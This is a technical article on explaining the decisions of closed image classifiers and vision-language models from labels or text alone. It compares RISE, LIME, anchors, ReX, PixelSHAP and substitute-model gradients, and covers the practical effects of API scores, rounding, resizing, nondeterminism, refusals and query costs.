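Zhang and colleagues demonstrated their method on images and text using GPT-Vision, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI has since replaced that model. The researchers used only a handful of pictures and judged the results by eye. They reported no deletion or insertion scores and did not compare their method with another.

For classification, they used the fixed answer format on pictures with at least two objects and set the target to each object in turn. They report that the maps distinguished a cat from a dog in the same picture. In a picture of many sheep, the map missed some of them, and for an apple it marked only part of it. They conclude that GPT-Vision relies on distinctive local features and does not consider global structure.

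The maps may have less interesting explanations. If any one of twenty sheep is enough for the answer "sheep", adding noise to one of them doesn't change the answer, so a map can leave that sheep dark even though the model recognised it. Saturation alone may explain the apple. Estimation error is also possible, since the 1,000 noisy copies listed in the paper are far too few for an accurate pixel-by-pixel map from labels.

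In a second group of pictures, the researchers deliberately set a wrong target. When they asked what would make a house a church, the map also marked a patch of sky, which they interpreted as representing the top of the church. That interpretation is reasonable, but one could explain almost any patch near the roof in a similar way. A map for an unrelated target, such as "bicycle", would show whether the patch had anything to do with churches.

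Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-Vision about the speed of two cars, and it wrongly picked the left one. The map they estimated from the similarity of embeddings concentrated on that car and was nearly blank over the right one. Their boldest claim, that the model cannot understand the concept of speed well from the image, rests on this single question.

This does not follow from the map. A model that estimated speed well from the blur around the left car's wheels could produce the same map, and a model that cannot estimate speed might be sensitive to both cars. The map shows where noise changes the surrogate loss, and many ways of reaching an answer can depend on the same region. The surrogate loss could also explain the map, because noise over the left car is likely to change an answer that names that car, whatever the question was. The wrong answer is some evidence of a failure on this one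 picture, and the map adds little to that evidence.

The researchers could have tested the inference with a few more queries. They could have asked about the cars' colours; if the map had stayed the same, it would have contained no information about speed. They could have mirrored the photograph to see whether the model picked the same car or the same side. They could also have used "left" against "right" as the target, so that changes in phrasing did not count.

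## Which methods work from labels or text without estimating a gradient?

A user can also test whether the left car matters to a model's answer by covering the car and asking again, which doesn't require estimating a gradient. Covering part of a picture changes it far more than faint noise does, so the answer changes more often. But something has to fill the covered area, and the result can depend on whether the fill is black, grey or a piece of another photograph.

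### Random masks

RISE, which finished a few points behind GEEX in Cai and Wunder's tests with class scores, hides random parts of the image many times over. It enlarges small random grids into full-sized masks and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If the $j$-th mask $m_j$ is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, then

$$M_i = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x \odot m)\mid m_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{\sum_j S(x \odot m_j)\,m_{j,i}}{\sum_j m_{j,i}}$$

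Nothing in this formula requires a continuous score. With the indicator $h$ in place of $S$, it becomes a count:

$$M_i \approx \frac{\text{number of masks that keep both pixel } i \text{ and the label}}{\text{number of masks that keep pixel } i}$$

Imagine two classifiers that respond only to a goldfish's head and tail. The either-part classifier answers "goldfish" if at least one part is visible, and the both-parts classifier does so only if both are. If each mask keeps each part with a probability of one half, the either-part classifier answers "goldfish" under all the masks that keep the head and 75% of the masks that keep any given background pixel. For the both-parts classifier, the figures are 50% and 25%. The head scores 25 percentage points above the background in both maps, so the two heatmaps look identical if the user rescales each to its own range.

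The background is not zero because RISE never subtracts anything. Let $p$ be the share of all masks under which the label survives, $q$ the probability that a mask keeps a pixel, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ the survival shares with pixel $i$ visible and hidden. Then

$$M_i = p + (1-q)(a_i - b_i)$$

Only the difference $a_i - b_i$ concerns the pixel. With 5,000 masks that each hide half the image, about 2,500 leave a given pixel visible, and if the label stays the same half the time, $M_i$ has a standard error of one percentage point. This is much more precise than the noise estimates because a 7 by 7 grid has 49 unknowns instead of 150,528, but it also makes the map coarser.

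If every mask changes the label, or none does, the map is flat. The user can fix this by hiding more or less of the image until the label stays the same about half the time. Like stronger noise, this changes what the map explains, because a part that matters when most of the image is hidden may be redundant when nearly all of it is visible.

Masks can also be chosen using the results of earlier ones instead of at random. In *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020) hide one square at a time. They choose the position and size of the next with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the squares tried so far to predict how much hiding any other square would change the class probability. On the VGG16 network, 200 queries per image were typically enough. If the classifier revealed only labels, each response would be 1 if the square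 changed the label and 0 if it didn't. For the either-part classifier, every square that covers only one part would give 0, so the search would have no guidance until a square happened to cover both.

### A linear fit to zeros and ones

The segments that LIME switches off at random are areas of similar colour or texture. With $z_{jk} = 1$ if segment $k$ is visible in the $j$-th copy and 0 if it is hidden, its linear fit minimises

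$$\sum_j \omega_j\Big(h_j - \beta_0 - \sum_k \beta_k z_{jk}\Big)^2$$

where the weight $\omega_j$ is larger for copies closer to the original. When every response $h_j$ is 0 or 1, the fitted line approximates the probability that the label survives, and $\beta_k$ is the number of points by which showing segment $k$ raises it.

If all copies count equally and half the segments are hidden, the head and the tail each get a coefficient of 0.5 for both imaginary classifiers. The linear fit is poor in both cases, and more queries would not improve it. For the either-part classifier, it predicts a survival probability of 1.25 for the intact photograph, because a linear fit cannot represent a rule that one of the two parts is enough.

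The weights change this. If $\omega_j$ falls by a constant factor with every hidden segment, the weighted fit equals an unweighted fit to masks that keep each segment with some higher probability $q$. The coefficient is $1 - q$ for the either-part classifier and $q$ for the both-parts classifier. At $q = 0.9$, the head's coefficient is 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.9 for the second. LIME therefore assigns little importance to redundant evidence when the weights favour nearly intact images, much as a gradient does under saturation. Two LIME maps of the same model can differ greatly if they use different weights.

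The segments also limit the map. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that LIME never refines its initial segmentation. They cite a study of brain scans in which LIME did badly because the segments had no medical meaning.

### Anchors: a region that keeps the label

A linear fit also doesn't show how far from the original image its coefficients still apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, raise this objection to LIME, which they had developed themselves, and propose anchors instead. An anchor for an image is a set of segments $c$ that keeps the label with high probability while other content replaces the rest:

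$$\text{precision}(c) = \mathbb{P}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } c\big) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model's label, $z$ is a random altered copy and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.05. The method looks for the smallest set that qualifies. The definition depends only on whether two labels are equal, so it applies unchanged when the service hides its scores.

The search starts with no segments and repeatedly adds the one that raises the precision most. It compares candidates by sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 600 queries to be 95% sure that a candidate's true precision is no more than 5 points below the observed share. Testing each of 15 segments that thoroughly would take 9,000 queries for the first step alone, so the algorithm stops sampling as soon as one candidate is clearly ahead. *GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) describes the later version of the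 method, which keeps several candidate sets because a purely greedy search can miss the best one. With the both-parts classifier, for example, neither the head nor the tail has any precision alone, so a greedy search has no basis for picking either.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to an Inception V3 network's label for a photograph of a zebra. When they filled the segments outside the anchor with other photographs, the network still labelled the image "zebra" about 95% of the time. The anchor contained neither the head nor all four legs, so the network could recognise a zebra without them.

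The composite images look like nothing in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and argue that an anchor that survives such replacements is more robust than one that survives grey patches. David and colleagues disagree and fill the gaps with a generative network trained on similar images. On handwritten digits with 15 segments, this raised the average time per explanation from 0.08 minutes to 34.87 minutes, and a trained encoder reduced it to 1.62 minutes. David and colleagues report that the resulting anchors can be smaller and more precise, but these anchors also depend on how the generator fills the gaps.

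An anchor is a region and does not rank pixels. For the either-part classifier, the method returns the head or the tail but does not show that the other would also have been enough.

### ReX: how small a part is enough?

ReX also looks for a region that suffices for the label, but it fills the rest with one fixed value and produces a map on the way. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a set of pixels that gives the original label when everything else is masked, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. The responsibility of a pixel is

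$$r_i = \frac{1}{\text{size of the smallest explanation that contains } i}$$

and 0 if no explanation contains it. In practice ReX counts parts of the image instead of pixels. As Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, put it, a part that suffices by itself has responsibility 1, and each part of a smallest sufficient set of five has 1/5. The head gets 1 from the either-part classifier and 1/2 from the both-parts classifier, so responsibility separates two cases that RISE and an unweighted LIME fit do not.

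The pseudocode in the 2026 paper doesn't match this definition. It counts how many other parts the user must hide before hiding a given part changes the label, then divides 1 by (count + 1). By this rule the head would get 1/2 from the either-part classifier and 1 from the both-parts classifier, the reverse of the scores under the definition. The paper's worked example and the account by Kelly and colleagues both follow the definition.

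Computing responsibility exactly would mean testing an exponential number of pixel sets. ReX approximates it with a search:

1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles and queries the 14 combinations that show some of them but not all.
2. It assigns responsibility to each rectangle according to the combinations that kept the label.
3. It takes the smallest combination that kept the label and splits its rectangles in the same way. If the combination has several rectangles, ReX splits one at a time and leaves the others visible.
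4. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats the procedure from 20 random starting splits, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels and averages the results.
6. It adds pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the label returns.

The search assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. The assumption would fail if the evidence were scattered in small pieces over the image, but Chockler and colleagues say they do not encounter this problem in practice.

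They prove that the number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of pixels, but a typical run needs far fewer queries than this bound. If one quarter of the visible area suffices at each split, a 224 by 224 image takes about seven rounds of 14 queries per start, or about 1,960 queries for all 20 starts. Combinations of several rectangles that keep the label take more. Step 6, as printed, adds one query per pixel in the explanation, or about 1,700 for an explanation covering 3.3% of the image. For object detectors, Kelly and colleagues counted 2,071 queries to explain ten YOLO detections one at a time, and 271 with a variant that explains all ten together.

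Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks. For ImageNet photographs, the table lists the share of the image that each map needed to restore the label, followed by the insertion score. The researchers divided the insertion score by the model's confidence in the whole image, so it can exceed 1.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% / 1.11 | 16.9% / 0.69 | 2.9% / 0.88 |
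| LIME | 6.5% / 0.99 | 22.5% / 0.73 | 4.9% / 0.82 |
| RISE | 10.3% / 0.89 | 33.6% / 0.60 | 6.2% / 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM (uses internal layers) | 4.9% / 1.01 | 62.8% / 0.29 | 3.4% / 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% / 0.53 | 47.1% / 0.48 | 34.1% / 0.50 |

ReX needed the smallest area on all three networks. It is designed to minimise area, so the insertion scores are a fairer test. On those scores, LIME beat ReX on the vision transformer for all four image collections. The paper's introduction gives the average size of an explanation as 3–5% of the image, but on the vision transformer it was 14–22%. The tools also ran with default settings instead of equal numbers of queries. Even so, the results are encouraging for a search that needs only labels.

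ReX scored much worse than integrated gradients on deletion, with 0.34 against 0.18 on ResNet50. Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality. In one of their examples, a photograph of a starfish, four separate regions each suffice for the label, so a deletion test has to destroy all four before the label changes. The either-part classifier supports their argument. Integrated gradients can get a low deletion score by scattering the deleted pixels across the image. Such scattering would also explain why it needed 41% of the image to restore the label.

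In another test, they pasted patches onto photographs without changing the label, so a good explanation should avoid the patch. On ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME, 88% for RISE and 92% for Kernel SHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values. Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion scores were nearly equal, as they would be for a random order of pixels, so 92% is probably about what a random explanation would score, and only ReX did better than that.

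*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses ReX to find a small change that makes a classifier relabel a healthy scan as "tumour". The method finds the most similar scan with a tumour label, takes the pixel values that ReX found sufficient for that label, and moves a patch of the healthy scan towards those values until its label changes. The paper tests this on 560 brain images and 277 skin images. One reason for using a second scan is that masking a healthy scan reveals little about its negative label, because there is no tumour to hide.

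### PixelSHAP: hiding whole objects

For models that answer in text, hiding objects reduces the number of queries further. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) describes PixelSHAP, which uses one open model to detect the objects in a photograph and another to trace their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides objects, repeats the question, and measures how similar the new answer's embedding is to the original's. It scores each object by its Shapley value for that similarity.

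Computing exact Shapley values for ten objects would require testing 1,024 combinations. PixelSHAP hides each object alone and then samples a few combinations, so it needs only slightly more queries than there are objects. Goldshmidt justifies this with a 92% correlation between single-object results and exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from earlier work on text prompts. Single-object results can miss the effect of interchangeable objects, like the sheep in the GPT-Vision demonstrations. Two such sheep would both get a value near zero because hiding one leaves the other visible, although their exact Shapley values are equal and together account for the whole effect.

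The shape of the mask used to hide an object also affects the results. A mask that follows the outline leaves a recognisable silhouette, and a rectangle covers parts of neighbouring objects. PixelSHAP's preferred mask is a rectangle that leaves the neighbouring objects uncovered. With GPT-4o, PixelSHAP ranked the target object first in 60.6% of cases using this mask, compared with 57.6% using the outline and 53.2% using the plain rectangle.

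The test used photographs from the COCO dataset. The table gives the results with the preferred mask for four models and for two simple rules that ignore the model. All four models now have newer successors.

| Model or rule | Target ranked first | Target in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 52.7% | 86.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.8% | 83.3% |
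| Pick the most central object | 37.5% | 75.9% |
| Pick the largest object | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The gain over the central object was 23 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini, but 15 for Llama and 12 for LLaVA. Goldshmidt describes it as 23 to 30 points across models.

GPT-4o wrote the questions and chose a target object as necessary for answering each one, but the tested model may have used a different object. If a model guesses the colour of a bus from the advertisement next to it, a correct map would mark the advertisement, yet this test would count that map as wrong. Goldshmidt concludes that more advanced models attend more precisely to relevant objects, but the scores could also differ because some models change their wording more than others when an irrelevant object disappears.

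PixelSHAP assigns values only to the objects its detector finds. For Zhang and colleagues' speed question, it would have scored the two cars but not the blur around their wheels.

### Recent methods that still need probabilities

Most of the newer search methods for multimodal models require more than text. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* divides the image into regions and searches for the set of $k$ regions that best preserves the probability of a class or of an answer's first token. Greedy search adds the best region at each step, so ranking all the regions in an image divided into 64 takes 2,080 evaluations. PhaseWin needs fewer evaluations, and EAGLE extends greedy search to generated text. The paper's own method, TRACE, samples sets of $k$ regions, keeps the sets that give the highest probability, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled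 in the next round.

With a bare label, greedy search gets stuck at once if no single region suffices, because every candidate scores 0. TRACE is easier to adapt. If it keeps exactly the sets that preserve the label, the frequency of region $i$ among them is, by Bayes' rule,

$$\mathbb{P}(i \text{ visible} \mid \text{label kept}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{label kept} \mid i \text{ visible})\;\mathbb{P}(i \text{ visible})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{label kept})}$$

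All regions are equally likely to be visible in the first round, so TRACE would rank them as RISE does with labels. Later rounds could concentrate on promising sets if some early sets keep the label. This adaptation appears untested.

Checking a finished mask requires only the model's text output. Applying a single TRACE mask corrected 94.4% of the errors Qwen2.5-VL-3B made by wrongly answering "yes" when asked whether an object was in the picture, and 96.0% of those made by LLaVA 1.5 7B. However, the search for those masks used token probabilities.

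Other methods need access to the network's internals. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes a word's score from the internal state at each image patch, averages the result over several resized or shifted versions of the image, and subtracts what the map shares with the maps of earlier words. This requires the hidden states and the output matrix, so access to every token probability would not be enough.

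### Gradients from a substitute model

A user can also avoid estimating gradients by computing exact ones on a substitute model. The substitute may be an existing open classifier that usually gives the same answers as the closed model, or one that the user trains on the closed model's labels for a large set of images. Training takes many queries, but the maps made afterward need none. The user can apply any gradient method to the substitute, but the resulting map explains the substitute rather than the closed model.

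Agreement in answers guarantees surprisingly little about agreement in reasons. Suppose that one classifier responds only to the fish and another only to the bowl. Across a collection of photographs, let the two signals be normally distributed around the decision threshold with correlation $\rho$. The share of photographs on which the classifiers agree is

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

At $\rho = 0.99$, the classifiers agree on 95.5% of the photographs, yet their gradients share no pixels. Only unusual pictures, such as an empty bowl or a goldfish in a pond, would reveal the difference.

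The pixels that suffice for a label seem to differ between real classifiers. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran ReX on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average area needed for the label ranged from about 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model, and the location differed significantly between architectures. In one photograph that several networks labelled "seashell", the pixels sufficient for ResNet152 did not overlap with those for another network. This lack of overlap may overstate the difference, because an image can contain several sufficient regions and ReX returns only the one it ranks highest. A single query can directly test whether the pixels that suffice for the substitute also suffice for the closed model, by showing the closed model only those pixels and checking whether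 the label stays the same.

A substitute's agreement with the closed model is more informative on noisy copies of an image than on photographs, because independent noise changes the fish and the bowl separately. The test adds noise $z$ to an image on the closed model's boundary. If the boundary is flat and the substitute's gradient $g$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the true boundary direction, the sign of $g \cdot z$ predicts the closed model's label for a share $1 - \theta/\pi$ of the copies. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, that share is 53.2%, which 1,000 queries can just distinguish from chance. Estimating the direction from labels with the same number of queries would reach a similarity of only 0.065. Checking a substitute's gradient therefore takes fewer queries than estimating one, and a substitute that scores high on this test is worth using for that image.

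### Small changes or removal

The table compares the methods for a user who sees only labels or text.

| Method | Queries per image | Finest detail | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradient at the label boundary | 100,000 for a similarity of 54% | Pixel | Which small changes tip the label? |
| RISE | 5,000–8,000 in tests with scores | Grid cell | How often does the label survive when this pixel is visible? |
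| LIME | 5,000 in Cai and Wunder's tests with scores | Segment | How much does showing this segment help to keep the label? |
| Anchors | Up to hundreds per candidate region | Segment | Which region keeps the label whatever replaces the rest? |
| ReX | About 2,000, plus extraction | Under 10 pixels | Which small region is enough? |
| PixelSHAP | Slightly more than the number of objects | Object | Which object's removal changes the answer most? |
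| Substitute model | None after training | Pixel | Which small changes affect a similar model? |

Hiding parts of an image takes fewer queries than estimating a gradient, mainly because there are fewer unknowns. Coarse noise gives an estimated gradient the same advantage, as the 16 by 16 grid showed. But the two methods still measure different things, the effect of small changes and the effect of removing a part, so their maps can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a classifier distinguishes goldfish from tench by the orange of the scales, and the photograph is close to the boundary. Slightly fading all the scales changes the label, so a gradient map marks them. Hiding any one patch of scales leaves plenty of orange elsewhere, so a map based on removing single patches shows nothing. If the photograph is instead far from every boundary, covering the whole fish changes the label but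 faint noise never does, so the gradient map is the one that shows nothing.

With only labels and a few thousand queries, ReX is the best-supported choice for finding which part of an image is enough to produce the answer. RISE with labels is simpler and shows alternatives that a single sufficient region leaves out. A gradient is worth estimating when the question is about small changes, such as whether slight fading or a faint mark could change a borderline diagnosis.

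## What do real image services do to the estimate?

The derivations so far assume that the model receives exactly the pixel values the user chose, and most also assume that the same image always gets the same answer. Commercial services don't guarantee either. But some return more than a label, which lets the user skip part of the problem.

### Many labels come with scores

Amazon Rekognition, an image-labelling service, gives each label a confidence between 0 and 100. In one example from its *DetectLabels* documentation, a photograph gets 98.4629 for "lighthouse" and 75.061 for "sea". According to Google Cloud's documentation, its Vision API gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and a "topicality" value for how relevant the label is to the whole image. A user could draw a separate saliency map for each of these two numbers.

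Zhang and colleagues attacked this same Vision API as a hard-label model. They may have ignored its scores on purpose, since the rival attacks in their comparison use only labels. Someone who wants a saliency map has no reason to ignore the scores, because working from labels takes more queries, especially far from the decision boundary.

The default settings can bring some of the trouble back, because Rekognition leaves out labels with confidence below 55 and the Vision API returns only ten labels. If noise lowers "goldfish" from 56 to 54 on Rekognition, the label disappears from the list, and a program that records missing labels as 0 measures a drop of 56 points instead of 2. Setting Rekognition's minimum confidence to 0 prevents this, as does requesting a longer list from the Vision API.

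The scores also differ from the softmax probabilities in the earlier examples. In another AWS example, a photograph of a tulip gets the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of 99.0562. These add up to far more than 100, so one score can rise without another falling. The values are identical, possibly because a broad label inherits the confidence of a narrower one. If so, a map for "plant" would repeat the map for "tulip".

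Multimodal models give less access to probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", which generate intermediate steps before answering. The same user still got some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the request also enforced a fixed answer format. GPT-4.1 returned them even with the fixed format. These are users' reports, and OpenAI has since released newer models. OpenAI's sample response for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still includes a field for log probabilities, but the field is empty.

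A fixed format makes labels easier to compare, but a user who enforces one might have to give up the probabilities. Asking for a one-word answer in the question, without enforcing a format, may provide both comparable labels and probabilities.

Anthropic's Claude gives the user only text. The request parameters in Anthropic's Ruby SDK have no option for log probabilities. For any other model, including Google's Gemini, it is worth sending one test request with the intended settings before planning a run of thousands.

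### Rounding, compression and resizing

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are $1/255 \approx 0.0039$ apart. A photograph's values lie exactly on these levels, so noise changes a stored value only if it exceeds half a step, or 0.00196. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the chance of that is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(|z| > \frac{1}{510}\right) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.00196}{0.001}\right)\right] \approx 0.05$$

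Rounding therefore erases 95% of the changes. The remaining 5% grow to a full step, almost four times the standard deviation of the noise. If $r$ is the change that survives in the file,

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] \approx 0.05 \times \left(\frac{1}{255}\right)^2 \approx 0.77\,\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r z] \approx 0.46\,\sigma^2$$

The file therefore still contains 77% of the noise's variance, concentrated in a few pixels. The estimate is less accurate because the user multiplies the scores by $z$, the noise they drew, while the model received $r$, the noise left after rounding. The squared correlation between the two is $0.46^2/0.77 \approx 0.27$, so for a linear score the user needs about 3.7 times as many queries. Multiplying by $r$ instead, and dividing by its variance, avoids the extra queries. To compute $r$, the user only has to round each noisy copy before sending it and subtract the original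 photograph from the result.

That repair doesn't help when the changes are so small that none survive rounding. The boundary search that Chen and colleagues use ends with very small steps. In the noise search by Liu and colleagues, the median distance between the photograph and the boundary image was 46.7. At that distance, the boundary search would change each pixel value of a 224 by 224 photograph by about 0.0000008 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a two-thousandth of half the gap between consecutive values that an ordinary image file can store, so if the boundary image is itself an ordinary file, every noisy copy is identical to it once saved. The user has to stop the search earlier and take larger steps, which makes the estimate less local. The label-changing noise in Liu and colleagues' search was typically 12% of the range, and at that size rounding erases only about 1% of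 the changes.

Clipping matters more when the noise is large. A white pixel can't get brighter, so the noise that reaches the model at that pixel is negative on average. Here too the user should work with the actual changes and subtract their mean at each pixel.

The file format can also alter the noise. PNG files store pixel values exactly, and all the services here with documented formats accept them, including Rekognition, OpenAI and, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds fine detail more coarsely than broad shading. Independent pixel noise is mostly fine detail, so JPEG removes much of it and spreads the rest across the block. A user who has to send JPEGs can reopen each file and measure the actual change, but changes to neighbouring pixels will be correlated, so the estimate will be a blurred gradient like the one GEEX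 gets from blurred noise.

The provider resizes the image on its side, where the user can't measure the result. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave two size limits, depending on the model. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449 on Claude models from version 4.7 onwards and to 1,456 by 819 on older ones. On the older models, if each new pixel averages the roughly seven old pixels it replaces, independent noise falls to about 38% of its original strength. The number of values also falls from 24.9 million to 3.6 million, so most of the queries would go towards distinguishing pixels that the service merges before they reach the model.

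It is better to shrink the photograph before adding the noise. Anthropic also has a setting that rejects oversized images instead of resizing them, which protects against mistakes. OpenAI's equivalent is a choice of detail level. At the "low" level, GPT-6 Astra receives an image that fits within 512 by 512 pixels, while at "original" the image keeps its dimensions unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The automatic setting means "high" for GPT-5.4 but "original" for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a user who compares models should set the level explicitly. Gemini has a comparable per-image setting, which OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* tested alongside OpenAI's in July 2026. For models without reasoning, the low level reduced accuracy on images with a lot of text, so the setting can change the answer and therefore the saliency map.

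After resizing, many of these models divide the image into patches, which are 28 by 28 pixels for Claude and 32 by 32 for OpenAI's newer models. This doesn't blur the noise as resizing does, since a patch can still pass on all its pixel values, but the patches suggest a natural grid for coarse noise. The goldfish photograph has exactly 64 of Claude's patches, so using one noise value per patch and colour channel reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to 192. With 1,000 queries at a flat label boundary, the similarity within this grid would be about 88%. A grid that cuts across the patches would have the same number of unknowns, but each patch would mix the noise of several cells. It appears that no one has tested whether aligning the grid with the patches helps in practice.

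### Different answers to the same image

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token. Anthropic warned in its documentation in September 2025 that even then the results "will not be fully deterministic".

The usual explanation is rounding. Each addition rounds its result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests there are. Normally the difference is too small to matter. But if "left" and "right" are almost tied as the next word, the difference can determine which one is chosen, and every later word depends on that choice. These near-ties occur for images near a decision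 boundary, which provide most of the information in label-based estimates.

Users also have fewer ways to reduce the randomness than before. Claude models released after Opus 4.6 do not accept top_k or support setting top_p, two parameters that restrict sampling to the most probable tokens.

To find out how much of the variation comes from the service, the user can send some of the noisy copies twice. Let $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ be the numbers computed from the two answers to copy $i$. With $k$ such pairs, and with $V$ for the variance of single answers over all the noisy copies,

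$$W = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_{i1}-s_{i2})^2, \qquad B = V - W$$

$W$ estimates the variance between identical queries, and $B$ estimates the variance due to the noise. If 84% of the copies keep the label "goldfish", then $V = 0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.134$. If the two answers disagree for 6% of the pairs, then $W = 0.03$ and $B = 0.104$, so the service's own variation accounts for about 22% of the total. Even a perfectly repeatable service would therefore reduce the number of queries needed by only 22% here. One or two hundred pairs are enough for this check, and the other copies need only one query each.

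A binary search is more fragile, since each step relies on the previous answer. If every answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, a search of 26 steps contains at least one error 55% of the time. Asking three times at each step and taking the majority lowers that chance to about 7%. In practice the last steps are the least reliable because they are closest to the boundary, and the search finds the point where the two answers are about equally likely.

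### Refusals, errors and updates

Image services sometimes return refusals that have nothing to do with the question. Claude refuses to name people in images, and OpenAI's system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Suppose a user asks what a man in a photograph is holding, and a few noisy copies of the photograph produce a refusal. Each refusal would score very low on text similarity to the original answer, so the map could mark the man's face because noise there triggers the refusal.

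The two effects can be separated. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the model answers a noisy copy at all, and $q(x)$ the probability that an answer, when there is one, keeps the label. The smoothed label probability is $p = aq$, so

$$\nabla p = q\,\nabla a + a\,\nabla q$$

The first term is about refusals and the second is about the label. To get a map of $q$ alone, the user discards the refusals and subtracts the mean of the remaining labels before averaging. The subtraction is necessary because the noise in the answered copies no longer averages to zero. The same queries also give a map of $a$, which is of interest if the question is why the model refused.

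Technical failures need different treatment. Rekognition returns an error when requests arrive too fast or the service has an internal fault, and the program should then resend the image. Google Cloud attaches an error field to each image's response and includes the list of labels only if detection succeeded. A program that reads a missing list as "not goldfish" would wrongly count a network fault as evidence about the fish.

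The model can also change during a run. Rekognition's responses include the version number of the labelling model, so the user can record it with every query and start again if it changes. For multimodal models, a dated model name such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 is safer than an undated one, but it fixes only part of the system. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 list a text watermark for three models that were already in service (Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6). Text watermarks commonly shift the choice of words. If this one does, a surrogate loss that is sensitive to wording could change even though the model's recognition of the image hasn't.

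Providers don't have to announce every change to their services, so a long run should include a check for changes. Every hundred queries or so, the user can resend the original photograph and the same few noisy copies that lie near the decision boundary. The noisy copies are the more sensitive test, because most updates won't change the label of a clear photograph.

The harm an update does depends on the order of the queries. In a single gradient estimate, an update that adds the same amount to every score makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it, because the noise patterns are independent of the time of the query. Integrated gradients is more vulnerable if the user works through the path in order, because after an update halfway, the scores for the dark images would come from the old model and those for the bright images from the new one. Shuffling the queries avoids this split, and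 GEEX does so automatically by drawing random positions. Sending mirrored pairs back to back also cancels a constant shift in every pair except the one that straddles the update.

### What one map costs

Multimodal services charge for images by the token. For OpenAI's newer models, each 32 by 32 pixel patch counts as 1.2 tokens, and the total is rounded up. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, which uses 1,229 tokens and costs $0.004916 at $4 per million tokens. Claude uses one token per 28 by 28 pixel patch. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed input at $4 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

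The table gives the cost of the images alone, for GEEX's 5,000 queries and for the 50,000 that integrated gradients would take with Zhang and colleagues' settings.

| Image and model | Tokens per image | 5,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224, OpenAI model at $4 per million | 59 | $1.18 | $11.80 |
| 224 × 224, Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 | $1.28 | $12.80 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, OpenAI model at $4 per million | 1,229 | $24.58 | $245.80 |
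| 1,024 × 1,024, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,369 | $27.38 | $273.80 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,369 | $6.85 | $68.45 |

The text of the question and answer costs extra. On Opus 5.5, where output costs $20 per million tokens, a 50-token question and a 10-token answer add $0.0004 per query, which is more than the small image costs. Over 50,000 queries, that comes to $20. If the model also generated 500 tokens of reasoning for each answer, those would add $500. OpenRouter likewise found that the detail level affects the final cost much less than the output tokens do. A user who wants many maps can therefore save money by turning reasoning off where possible and asking for a one-word answer, but the maps then explain how the model answers without reasoning.

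Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. This suits random noise and random masks, where the user can prepare all the images in advance, but not ReX or a binary search, where each query depends on earlier answers. Services also allow several images in one request (up to 1,500 for OpenAI), but sending noisy copies together doesn't reduce the number of image tokens, and the model's answer about one copy could then depend on the others.

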